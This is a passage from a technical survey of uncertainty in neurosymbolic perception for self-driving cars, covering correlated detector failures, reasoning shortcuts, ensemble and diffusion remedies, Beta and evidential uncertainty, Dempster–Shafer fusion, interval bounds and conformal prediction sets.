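The bounds matter more for rare events, such as two detectors failing at once. If each detector misses 10% of pedestrians, the probability that both miss the same pedestrian is between 0 and 0.1. If the misses are independent, it is 0.01, or 10 pedestrians in 1,000, but the true number could be 100 if both detectors fail on the same dark or half-hidden figures. Assuming independence is riskier with better detectors because the estimate can be too low by a larger factor. If each detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, the estimate is that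 both miss one in a million, but the upper limit is one in 1,000.

The correlation $\rho$ between the two events determines where the probability falls:

$$P(A \wedge B) = ab + \rho\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}$$

A correlation of 0.2 raises the probability of a pedestrian in the path only from 0.81 to 0.828, but it nearly triples the probability of a joint miss, from 0.01 to 0.028.

Calibrating each score separately cannot reveal the correlation, because each calibration curve covers only one concept. A team can instead treat "pedestrian in the path" as a single concept, count how often it is true in labelled frames, and calibrate the rule's output directly. This corrects only that rule, so every other combination of concepts needs its own count.

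### What independence means for an image

Most neurosymbolic models assume conditional independence, meaning that once the image is known, learning whether one concept holds does not change the probability of another. This still allows concepts such as pedestrians and zebra crossings to appear together often. If a sharp image clearly shows both, the assumption holds because the presence of each is already certain.

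The independence assumption fails when the image is ambiguous. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken et al., 2024) uses the example of a traffic light that cannot be red and green at once. If glare hides which lamp is lit, each may score 0.5. Both scores can be calibrated, but a model that assumes independence gives a probability of 0.25 to both lamps being lit and 0.25 to neither. The correct probabilities are 0.5 for red alone and 0.5 for green alone. A van blocking the view of a crossing can create the same kind of dependence.

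### Right answers from wrong concepts

Assuming that concepts are independent causes a further problem during training. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so many neurosymbolic models learn from the final answers alone. Training adjusts the network until the rules produce the right answers, but they can sometimes do so even when the network has learned a wrong mapping from images to concepts, called a reasoning shortcut.

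In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) describe a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If the network classifies every pedestrian as a red light, the car still stops, and the training loss does not change. The error becomes dangerous when a second rule uses the same concepts, such as one that lets the car pass a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. When there is a pedestrian, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, and the car drives at the person.

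van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, reproduced the problem in a very small task. The network sees two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and the program answers whether they differ. This is the logical function XOR. The network never learns which digit is which, and two readings fit all the answers.

| Digits shown | Correct reading | Swapped reading | Do they differ? |
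|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | no |
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | yes |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | yes |
| 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | no |

The model learned to give the right answers in all 20 training runs, but in 11 of them it swapped the digits and was highly confident in the wrong reading. Nothing in the data favours either reading, so the random starting weights determine which one the model learns. The average expected calibration error (ECE) for the digits was 55%, but it was close to zero in the runs with the correct reading and close to 100% in the others.

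### Why an independent model cannot stay undecided

Since the data cannot determine which reading is right, a well-calibrated model should split its probability evenly between them. Given images of a 0 and a 1, it should assign 0.5 to the pair (0, 1) and 0.5 to (1, 0). The two digits differ in either case, so the final answer would still have a probability of 1.

A model that treats the two digits as independent cannot be undecided between (0, 1) and (1, 0) while ruling out (0, 0) and (1, 1). It outputs one probability for each image, and when it is undecided, each digit has a 0.5 chance of being a 1. Multiplying these probabilities gives each of the four pairs a probability of 0.25. The probability that the digits differ is then only 0.5, so the model no longer solves the task.

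No other choice of probabilities helps. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that the first and second digits are 1. The model gives the wrong answer with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Neither term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both terms are zero. One of the two probabilities must then be 0 and the other 1. To answer perfectly, the model must therefore be certain about both digits, whether or not it has swapped them.

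The driving rule has a similar effect. In a scene that requires a stop, the probability that the model fails to conclude "stop" is $(1-p)(1-r)$, where $p$ is the pedestrian score and $r$ is the red-light score. If both scores are 0.5, this probability is 0.25. It is zero only if at least one score is 1, even when the model has no evidence about which of the two is present.

Van Krieken and colleagues prove more generally that an independent model can spread its probability over all the indistinguishable readings only if the unresolved concepts can take any combination of values without changing the answer. For example, if the answer depends only on the first of two concepts, the model can remain unsure about the second. Such cases are rare in practice, because a useful rule normally depends on the concepts it mentions.

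### The dispute over independence

The 2024 paper had already argued that assuming independence biases models towards certainty. In its traffic-light example, the training loss is lowest when the model is certain that red is off or certain that green is off, even without evidence for either. Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, object that this setting is atypical because the model trains only on examples that obey the rule. Ordinary training also includes examples that break it.

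An experiment tested the difference using handwritten digits in place of the lamps, 1 for lit and 0 for unlit. An example was valid unless both lamps were lit. The independent model learned to recognise all four combinations when trained on both valid and invalid examples. When trained only on valid examples, it reported both lamps as unlit for every input. A more flexible network, with one softmax over the four combinations, did worse than the independent model even when trained on both kinds of example. It tended to assign all valid scenes to the same combination.

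Their second objection is that DeepProbLog is a complete programming language, so a programmer can represent dependence by adding helper variables. In the XOR task, for example, the program could include an extra fact, "swapped", with a fixed probability of 0.5, and reverse both digits when it is true. All the facts would still be independent of one another, but the two valid pairs would each get a probability of 0.5 and the final answer would stay certain.

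van Krieken and colleagues reply that the traffic-light test contains no reasoning shortcut. An invalid example can only mean that both lamps are lit, so it works as a label for what a 1 looks like, and the network can then work out the 0. XOR training also includes both kinds of answer, but neither reveals a digit. They accept the point about helper variables, but note that the standard benchmarks supply a fixed program without them. A programmer also has to foresee a swap before adding a variable for it.

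The papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Assuming that concepts are independent does little harm when the rules and the data determine every concept, but otherwise it prevents a model from representing its uncertainty accurately. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, call independence "a modelling choice" and list several kinds of model that represent dependent concepts directly.

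Experiments by van Krieken and colleagues show that dropping independence is not enough to solve the problem. They compared the ordinary loss, which rewards only right answers, with one that also rewards spreading probability evenly over every concept combination that gives the right answer. All the models in the table gave the right final answer more than 99.7% of the time.

| Model | Loss | Lamps: concept accuracy | Lamps: concept ECE | XOR: concept accuracy | XOR: concept ECE |
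|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | ordinary | 99.9% | 0.2% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| One softmax over four pairs | ordinary | 69.3% | 29.7% | 53.6% | 45.0% |
| One softmax over four pairs | even spread | 75.7% | 0.8% | 45.6% | 6.6% |
| Second digit given the first | ordinary | 99.9% | 0.1% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Second digit given the first | even spread | 88.8% | 15.0% | 51.0% | 10.2% |

The model that predicts the second digit from the first can express the undecided state, but with the ordinary loss it was as badly calibrated on XOR as the independent model. The even-spread loss lowered its ECE on XOR from 55.0% to 10.2%, but raised it on the lamps from 0.1% to 15.0%. A developer therefore needs to know whether a task has shortcuts before choosing the loss. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes a tool that estimates how many there are before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis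 of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) formulates this as the logic problem of whether the rules allow exactly one mapping.

### An ensemble that disagrees on purpose

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, represent the undecided state by averaging several networks. BEARS trains them one after another. Network $t$ maximises

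$$\log p_t(y \mid x) + \gamma_1\,\mathrm{KL}\Bigl(p_t(c \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}p_j(c \mid x)\Bigr) + \gamma_2\,H\bigl(p_t(c \mid x)\bigr)$$

The first term rewards predicting the right final answer $y$ for the image $x$. The second rewards predicting the concepts $c$ differently from the average of the networks so far, and the third rewards uncertainty about the concepts. The weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ balance the three terms.

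In the XOR task, one network could learn the correct reading and another the swapped one. Each network predicts the two concepts independently and with certainty, but their average gives 0.5 to each valid pair and 0 to the other two. In the driving example, one network might report both pedestrians and red lights as "pedestrian", and another might report both as "red light". Averaging the two networks gives "pedestrian" and "red light" 0.5 each, while "green light", which both networks read correctly, keeps its high score.

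The result depends on the order of calculation. If the rule layer applies the stopping rule to each network's scores and then averages the conclusions, the probability of "stop" is 1. If it averages the scores first and then treats them as independent, the probability is 0.75, and it loses the advantage of using an ensemble.

Marconato and colleagues tested BEARS on sums of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, chosen so that only the 0 could be identified from the sums. Without BEARS, DeepProbLog had an ECE of 2% for its final answers but 69% for the digits, so a calibration test on the answers would have missed the problem. BEARS lowered the ECE for the digits to 37%, although it raised the ECE for the answers to 9%. General methods for reducing overconfidence helped much less. Randomly switching off neurons left the ECE for the digits at 69%, a Laplace approximation lowered it to 65%, and an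 ordinary ensemble lowered it to 64%. The first two methods use variations of a single trained network, which are likely to share its shortcut.

The main drawback of BEARS is its training time, which grows in proportion to the number of networks. Five to ten networks were enough in these experiments.

### Filling in concepts step by step

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, use a single network that predicts concepts in stages. At first, every concept is masked. The network predicts all the masked concepts independently, the system fixes some of them, and the network predicts the rest again with the fixed ones as additional input. This continues until no masks remain.

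In the XOR task, the first digit might come out as 0 or 1 with equal probability. The network then gives a high probability to the opposite value for the second digit. Over many repetitions, about half of the samples are (0, 1) and half are (1, 0). The digits in the finished samples are therefore dependent, even though each step assumes independence. Fixing both digits in the same step would bring back the original problem.

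To make a prediction, the system draws several complete sets of concepts, runs the program on each, and takes the most common answer. The three terms of the training loss train the network to restore masked concepts, to reach the right answer, and to cover every set of concepts that fits the answer. Correct concepts are not available during training, so the network restores concepts it has sampled itself.

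Sampling makes larger problems feasible because it avoids counting every possible world. In one test, the model had to find a lowest-cost path across a map of 30 by 30 cells, each with one of five possible costs. It succeeded in 97.4% of cases, compared with 80.9% for the best of the other approximate methods that also predicted costs in five levels.

### Results on a driving task

BDD-OIA is a dataset of dashcam images labelled with safe actions, such as driving forward, stopping or turning left. In 2025, van Krieken and colleagues compared three methods on this dataset. The models learn concepts such as "pedestrian" and "red light" from the action labels and a set of rules. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are averages over concepts or actions.

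| Method | Concept ECE | Concept F1 | Action F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, independent concepts | 38.9% | 10.4% | 63.7% |
| BEARS | 16.0% | 19.3% | 60.8% |
| Neurosymbolic diffusion model | 18.9% | 18.5% | 61.7% |

BEARS and the diffusion model more than halved the concept ECE but lowered action F1 by two to three points. Recognition of the concepts remained poor. If precision and recall for "pedestrian" were both 19%, about four in five reported pedestrians would be false, and the network would miss about four in five real ones. Lower confidence in such concepts is useful because it can make a second rule abstain or trigger a request for help, but it does not make the concepts good enough for that rule to work.

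### Temperature scaling and labelled concepts

Temperature scaling cannot repair a swapped concept. Suppose a network has swapped the digits 0 and 1, so that it gives an image of a 1 a score of 0.01 for "1" and an image of a 0 a score of 0.99. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 10 changes these scores to 0.39 and 0.61. No temperature can move either score past 0.5, so the digits stay swapped. The scaling also makes the final answer worse, because the computed probability that two different digits differ drops from 0.98 to 0.53. If only the final answers have labels, fitting will not produce such a temperature, because the answers are already right.

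If a network cleanly swaps two concepts, Platt scaling with a negative slope could reverse the swap, but only labelled digits would show that the slope should be negative. Even with labels, Platt scaling fails if the network merges two concepts, because no function of the scores can separate pedestrians from red lights when both get identical scores.

Labelling concepts addresses the cause. In the XOR task, one image labelled "1" is enough to rule out the swapped reading if the network recognises other 1s as similar. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) uses one labelled image per digit in this way. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) compares each new image with the average internal representation of each concept's labelled examples. On another digit-sum task with many shortcuts, one labelled image per digit raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from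 4% to 96%.

Driving images were much harder. On BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 21 concepts in each of 126 images. Concept F1 rose from 8% to 16%, but the standard deviations were 13 and 15 points, so the gain is uncertain. Concept collapse, a measure of how far the network merges different concepts, improved more clearly, falling from 82% to 35%.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* explains that, in the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, that is about 2.1 million combinations. Processing each object separately reduces the number of labels needed, because a label for a pedestrian in one scene then also applies in others. Choosing carefully what to label also helps. On a task with coloured shapes, Marconato and colleagues used the uncertainty from BEARS to decide which objects to label, and concept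 accuracy exceeded 90% after 50 labels. With random choices, or with DeepProbLog's own uncertainty, accuracy levelled off at about 75%.

A detector trained on labelled pedestrians and red lights is unlikely to swap them, so shortcuts are mainly a risk for networks that learn concepts through the rules. The Fréchet bounds apply to both kinds of network, because a network that does not swap two concepts can still get both wrong in the same frames.

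## Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves

A pedestrian score of 0.8 may be based on about a hundred labelled frames like the current one, or on only eight. The rule layer receives the same number in both cases, with no indication of how reliable it is. Some systems therefore pass on second-order uncertainty, meaning a distribution or an interval over the probability itself.

### The same mean from different amounts of evidence

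The Beta distribution is the usual choice for an uncertain probability $p$. Its parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ work like counts of frames with and without a pedestrian. With $s = \alpha + \beta$,

$$\mu = \frac{\alpha}{s} \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{s+1}$$

If all values of $p$ are equally plausible initially, the distribution is Beta(1,1), and each labelled frame adds 1 to one of the parameters. Seven frames with a pedestrian and one without give Beta(8,2), while 79 with and 19 without give Beta(80,20).

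| | Beta(8,2) | Beta(80,20) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled frames | 8 | 98 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Chance that $p$ is below 0.7 | 20% | 1% |
| Mean after six more frames without a pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.75 |

For a single decision, the expected loss from braking or driving on depends only on the mean, so a wide spread alone is no reason for the car to brake more readily. In *Can we trust our models?*, Hoarau (2026) proves a related result for epistemically calibrated models, meaning those for which, among all inputs that get the same distribution, the true frequency equals the mean of that distribution. For such a model, the spread adds no information about the label beyond the mean. If frames with a wide spread contain pedestrians less often than their means imply, the means are wrong and need correcting.

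The spread matters for other choices, such as which frames a team should label next and whether a rule should slow the car or call a person because the evidence is limited. It also affects the uncertainty in totals. Over 1,000 frames of the same kind, the expected number of pedestrians is 800 under both distributions, but the standard deviation of that count is about 121 for Beta(8,2) and 42 for Beta(80,20).

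### Getting a spread out of a network

A perception network does not count similar frames, so it needs another way to estimate the spread. Four methods are common.

| Method | Output for "pedestrian" | Training | Work per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of five networks | Five scores | Five full trainings | Five passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout with 20 samples | Twenty scores | One training | Twenty passes |
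| Laplace approximation, last layer only | As many sampled scores as needed | One training and a curvature calculation | One pass and cheap sampling |
| Evidential network | $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | One training with a special loss | One pass |

The networks in a deep ensemble differ in their random starting weights and in the order of the training data. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network and randomly switches off some of its neurons on each pass. A Laplace approximation draws alternative weights from a bell curve around the trained weights, which is wide where changing a weight hardly affects the training loss. An evidential network directly outputs the parameters of the distribution, which is a Dirichlet (the multi-class version of the Beta) when there are more than two classes.

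Matching the mean and variance of sampled scores gives a Beta distribution. Five scores of 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 have a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.005, which gives $s = 0.16/0.005 - 1 = 31$ and Beta(24.8, 6.2). *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) uses the standard deviation of several models' stop-sign probabilities in a similar way and describes it as a heuristic stand-in for the unknown uncertainty.

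The samples also give separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If $H$ is the entropy of a prediction, measured in bits, then

$$\underbrace{H(\text{average prediction})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\text{average of } H(\text{each prediction})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \text{epistemic}$$

If four networks all score a shape at 0.5, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it is aleatoric. If two score it at 0.95 and two at 0.05, the total is still 1 bit, but 0.71 bits of it are epistemic, because the scores are fairly confident and conflict with each other. *JUCAL* calibrates an ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately.

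The main objection to ensembles in a car is the amount of computation they need. For object detection in driving, *GroupEnsemble* (2026) proposes a kind of ensemble that needs less computation and performed about as well as Monte Carlo dropout. Combined with dropout, it beat deep ensembles on some metrics with much less computation. Ensembles can also do badly with little data. In *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction* (2026), a five-network ensemble trained on 272 molecules had a 69% higher error than a single evidential network.

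### How well the estimates separate the two kinds

A deep ensemble's epistemic estimate depends on how much its networks disagree, so it can stay low when they all make the same mistake. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, show this with an ensemble trained to fit a curve from noisy points. In one region the curve oscillates quickly and the data have almost no noise, so nearly all the uncertainty there should be epistemic. The networks all smoothed over the oscillations and made similar predictions, so the epistemic estimate stayed low and the error appeared as noise in the aleatoric estimate. A rule that requests help only when epistemic uncertainty is high would not have triggered. Five pedestrian detectors trained on the same images could fail in the same way.

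*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty, including all four in the table above, on images that many people had labelled. The proportion of people who chose each class serves as its true probability, which makes it possible to calculate how much worse a network's prediction is on each image than the best possible prediction. This excess error, called regret, is what epistemic uncertainty should identify. On 10,000 everyday photographs with about 50 labels each, the ranking of the methods by regret had little in common with their ranking by how well they spotted unfamiliar images (rank correlation 0.18 for images similar to the training data and 0.04 for very different ones). A method that is good at flagging unfamiliar scenes may therefore not be good at flagging frames where the network's probability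 is wrong.

In an earlier benchmark, Mucsányi and colleagues found a rank correlation of at least 0.78 between the estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty, and took this as a sign that methods do not separate them. Paplhám and colleagues object that the true quantities are also correlated, at 0.87 on the photographs, because networks make most of their errors on ambiguous images. But the methods also did poorly on data where the two quantities clearly differ, which is the fairest test. On two such datasets, the best weighted combination of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal than its best single estimate. None of the images came from driving, but the result gives little support to a rule that treats the two estimates as separate facts.

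The size of the spread can also be tested. Hoarau compares the variance a model outputs with the squared distance between its sampled scores and the observed frequency. On ten yes-or-no tasks made from small photographs, Monte Carlo dropout did well. Bayesian logistic regression, a simple linear model, was almost perfectly calibrated on artificial data that suited it but among the worst on the photographs.

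### The case against evidential networks

Evidential networks are attractive because they need only one pass and output exactly what a Beta-based rule layer needs. The trouble is what their training rewards. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that a wide class of these methods trains the network towards a fixed target. If a fraction $p$ of images like the current one show a pedestrian, the target for a yes-or-no concept is

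$$\text{Beta}\Bigl(1 + \frac{p}{\lambda},\ 1 + \frac{1-p}{\lambda}\Bigr)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a setting that the developer chooses before training, and the formula does not include the number of training images. For $p = 0.8$, the target is Beta(9,3) with $\lambda = 0.1$ and Beta(81,21) with $\lambda = 0.01$. Their standard deviations are 0.12 and 0.04, the same as those of the two distributions at the start of this section, but the difference now comes from the choice of $\lambda$ rather than from 90 extra labelled frames.

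In experiments, Shen and colleagues found that the epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved. They conclude that these networks can detect unfamiliar inputs but that the networks' uncertainty has no statistical meaning. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues similarly describe the epistemic uncertainty as relative rather than absolute in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024). A rule could use it to rank frames but could not treat it as a count of evidence.

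To remedy this, Shen and colleagues trained several networks on random subsets of the data, then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Its uncertainty did shrink with more data, and it was among the best methods at detecting unfamiliar images. It still runs in one pass, but training takes more computation because the other networks must be trained first.

*Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) cites a finding by Durasov and colleagues that the standard evidential losses do not carry over directly to object detectors. Background regions far outnumber objects, which makes the network underconfident about real detections, and for a braking rule this is more dangerous than overconfidence.

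### Opinions, and an "and" of two uncertain facts

Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, rewrites a Beta distribution in a form that is easier to use in rules. An opinion has four parts: belief $b$, disbelief $d$, uncertainty $u$ and a base rate $a$, which is the probability to assume without any evidence. The first three sum to 1. With a prior weight $W$, usually 2, the mapping is

$$b = \frac{\alpha - aW}{s} \qquad d = \frac{\beta - (1-a)W}{s} \qquad u = \frac{W}{s} \qquad \mu = b + a\,u$$

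With a base rate of 0.5, Beta(8,2) becomes the opinion (0.70, 0.10, 0.20, 0.5) and Beta(80,20) becomes (0.79, 0.19, 0.02, 0.5). Both still have a mean of 0.8. A rule can now test $u$ directly, for example "if $u$ is above 0.1, slow down". It can also distinguish complete ignorance, (0, 0, 1, 0.5), from a well-measured coin flip, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0.5), although both have a probability of 0.5.

Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Logic Programming with Beta-Distributed Random Variables*, label the facts of a logic program with Beta distributions. For "pedestrian and in the path", they compute the mean and variance of the product of two independent probabilities:

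$$\mu_Z = \mu_X\mu_Y \qquad \sigma_Z^2 = (\mu_X^2 + \sigma_X^2)(\mu_Y^2 + \sigma_Y^2) - \mu_Z^2$$

The product of two Beta variables is not generally a Beta variable. Moment matching replaces the product with the Beta distribution that has the same mean and variance.

| | Both facts Beta(8,2) | Both facts Beta(80,20) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the conclusion | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 0.05 |
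| Matched distribution | Beta(7.2, 4.0) | Beta(72.0, 40.5) |
| Chance that the true probability is below 0.5 | about 16% | about 0.1% |

A rule that lets a car enter a junction could require the last figure to be below 1%. Only the second conclusion would meet this requirement, although the two would look the same if each were reported only as a probability of 0.64.

Subjective logic has its own "and" operator, which keeps the mean at 0.64 but by design leaves more uncertainty, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for two facts with Beta(8,2). Both calculations assume that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated. If the same network supplies both scores and is equally wrong about both, the mean rises to 0.65 and the standard deviation to 0.18.

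### When a circuit uses the same fact twice

Larger programs often use a fact in several places, so the errors in the resulting terms are related. Suppose a circuit computes the probability that something is in the path by adding the probabilities of "a pedestrian is in the path" and "something other than a pedestrian is in the path". If "pedestrian" and "in path" are both Beta(8,2), the sum should have the same distribution as "in path", with a standard deviation of 0.12. Moment matching that treats the two terms as independent gives 0.17. This ignores the fact that an error in the pedestrian score raises one term and lowers the other by the same amount.

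Experiments by Cerutti and colleagues in 2018 show a similar error. The test program infers who smokes from stress and the influence of friends. They chose true probabilities for its facts, simulated ten observations of each, and compared the computed probabilities with the true ones. The typical error was 0.101 with moment matching and 0.151 with the standard operators of subjective logic. Moment matching was too cautious, predicting an error of 0.173 from its own spread, while subjective logic was overconfident, predicting only 0.118.

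*Handling Epistemic and Aleatory Uncertainties in Probabilistic Circuits* (Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) solves the problem by tracking covariances, which measure how the errors at different points in the circuit vary together. The table below shows the results for a network of nine yes-or-no variables.

| Method | Actual error, 10 observations | Predicted error | Actual error, 100 observations | Predicted error |
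|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment matching with covariances | 0.151 | 0.147 | 0.054 | 0.057 |
| Moment matching, assuming independence | 0.151 | 0.186 | 0.054 | 0.097 |
| Subjective-logic operators | 0.208 | 0.156 | 0.084 | 0.059 |

The covariances do not affect the means, so they leave the actual error unchanged, but they make the predicted error almost correct. A simpler alternative is to draw a value from each Beta distribution, run the ordinary circuit, and repeat. Cerutti and colleagues needed more than 200 repetitions to estimate the spread as well as the covariance method does. The same approach works for an ensemble. As with BEARS, the rule layer should process each network's scores separately before averaging the conclusions.

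These experiments test only the circuit's arithmetic, because the Beta distributions came from simulated counts and their spread was correct by construction. If an evidential network supplied the distributions, the circuit would accurately propagate the effect of $\lambda$ to the conclusion.

### Dempster–Shafer theory and conflicting evidence

Dempster–Shafer theory assigns weight, called mass, to sets of possibilities as well as to single ones. A camera that detects an upright shape can assign 0.7 to "pedestrian", 0.1 to "not a pedestrian" and 0.2 to "either". For a yes-or-no question, these three masses are the belief, disbelief and uncertainty of an opinion. With more classes, the theory can also assign mass to "pedestrian or cyclist" without dividing it between the two, which a list of class probabilities cannot do.

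Dempster's rule combines two independent sources. It multiplies every mass from one source by every mass from the other and assigns each product to the overlap of the two sets. Products with no overlap form the conflict $K$. The rule discards them and rescales the rest:

$$m(A) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C) \qquad K = \sum_{B \cap C = \emptyset} m_1(B)\,m_2(C)$$

If an infrared sensor gives the same masses as the camera, then $K$ is 0.14, and the combined masses are 0.90 for "pedestrian", 0.06 for "not a pedestrian" and 0.05 for "either". The agreement strengthens the belief in "pedestrian" and reduces the uncertainty. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* cites work by Li and colleagues that combines colour and infrared images this way to stabilise pedestrian detection.

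Dempster's rule can produce badly wrong results when sources disagree, as Lotfi Zadeh pointed out in 1979. Suppose the camera gives 0.99 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to "cyclist", while the infrared sensor gives 0.99 to "animal" and 0.01 to "cyclist". The only label they share is "cyclist", with a product of 0.0001. Rescaling raises its mass to 1, so the combined result is complete certainty in a label that each sensor gave only 0.01.

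Defenders of the rule reply that ordinary probabilities have the same problem. Multiplying the two lists of scores and rescaling them also gives "cyclist" a probability of 1, because each sensor gave zero to the other's top-scoring class. On this view, the zeros cause the problem. If 0.05 is moved from each sensor's top-scoring class to "any of the three", the rule then gives 0.48 for "pedestrian", 0.48 for "animal" and only 0.01 for "cyclist".

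This repair works only if the sensor outputs include some uncertainty, and an overconfident network's output does not. A rule should therefore also check $K$, which measures the conflict between sensors and is 0.9999 in Zadeh's case and still 0.90 after the repair. A rule that slows the system down when $K$ is high uses the information about this conflict that rescaling removes.

Dempster–Shafer methods can also understate their uncertainty without such a clash. Cerutti and colleagues tested a version in 2021 on the nine-variable network with ten observations. Its predicted error was 0.087, but its actual error was 0.154.

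### Intervals through a circuit

An interval gives only a lower and an upper limit for a probability. In the section on probabilistic logic, the braking circuit gives the probability of braking as $r + (1-r)ab$. Suppose "pedestrian" ($a$) is between 0.80 and 0.95, "in path" ($b$) between 0.70 and 0.90, and "red light" ($r$) between 0.30 and 0.40. The probability of braking is lowest when all three are at their lower limits and highest when all three are at their upper limits, so it lies between 0.692 and 0.913.

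A faster method computes limits at every step of the circuit. $ab$ lies between 0.56 and 0.855, and $1-r$ between 0.60 and 0.70. Their product lies between 0.336 and 0.599, and adding $r$ gives a range from 0.636 to 0.999. This range is safe but too wide, because its lower end uses a red-light probability of 0.40 in the factor $1-r$ and 0.30 in the added $r$. A check that requires at least 0.65 would pass with the exact limits but fail with the fast ones.

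Manginas and colleagues explain why exact limits can be slow to compute. The extremes always occur where every input is at one of its own limits, but it is generally not obvious which one, so $n$ inputs can require checking $2^n$ combinations. Even with a compiled circuit, the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly in every case. Their verifier therefore uses the fast method for the whole system, starting with a range for each pixel and computing limits through the neural network and then through the rules.

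The loss of precision was tested on sums of handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.001. For sums of five digits, the average lower and upper limits on the probability of the correct answer were 0.716 and 0.958 with the fast method, and 0.731 and 0.928 when only the rules were calculated exactly. The verifier could certify 76.7% of examples with the fast method and 78.3% with the exact one. With pixel changes of up to 0.01, the exact calculation did not finish a single five-digit example in 72 hours. On dashcam images, the fast method took about 0.09 seconds per frame.

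Upper and lower limits on a network's confidence under permitted pixel changes let a rule act on the worst case. A car could proceed only if the lower limit is high enough, since the confidence is guaranteed not to fall below it for any image within those changes. But the interval between the limits can still be very narrow when the network confidently misreads an unfamiliar vehicle.

Intervals derived from opinions, for example from $b$ to $b+u$, can express a lack of evidence. Beta(8,2) gives 0.70 to 0.90, and Beta(80,20) gives 0.79 to 0.81. If "and" joins two independent facts with the same distribution, the lower limits are 0.49 and 0.62, so a rule that requires 0.6 would accept only the conclusion with more evidence. These limits are not worst cases, because the true probability can lie outside the interval. The chance that it lies inside is 58% under Beta(8,2) and only about 20% under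 Beta(80,20).

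## Passing sets of possible labels through rules

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a prediction set, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", that is guaranteed to contain the true label with a chosen probability, often 90%. The share of cases in which the set contains the true label is called coverage. An interval derived from an opinion has no such guarantee of containing the true probability.

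### Building a prediction set

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs $n$ labelled images from outside the training set. It has three steps.

1. Score each calibration image by how little the classifier believed the true label, for example $s_i = 1 - p_{\text{true}}$.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the permitted share of misses. Call it $q$.
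3. For a new image, keep every label $y$ with $1 - p_y \le q$.

With 99 calibration images and $\alpha = 0.1$, the position is 90. If the 90th score is 0.85, the set keeps every label with a softmax score of at least 0.15. An image that scores 0.936 for pedestrian, 0.047 for cyclist and 0.017 for background gets the set {pedestrian}. An image that scores 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 for the same labels gets {pedestrian, cyclist}.

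The guarantee is

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha$$

It assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. In the example, the new image's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, and the set contains the true label if the rank is 90 or lower. The formula uses $n+1$ to include the new image. With 100 calibration images, the ordinary 90% quantile is the 90th score, which gives coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the formula uses the 91st score instead.

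High coverage requires many calibration images, because the position cannot exceed $n$. Coverage of 99.9% requires at least 999 images, and with fewer the set has to contain every label.

The scores do not have to be calibrated, because poor scores make the sets larger rather than lowering coverage. *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) points out that random scores give sets that contain, on average, a fraction $1-\alpha$ of all labels. With ten classes and 90% coverage, that is an average of nine labels per set.

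### What the guarantee averages over

Coverage is an average over scenes. If 90% of frames are from daylight and have 95% coverage, and the rest are from night, coverage at night can be as low as 45% and the average will still be 90%.

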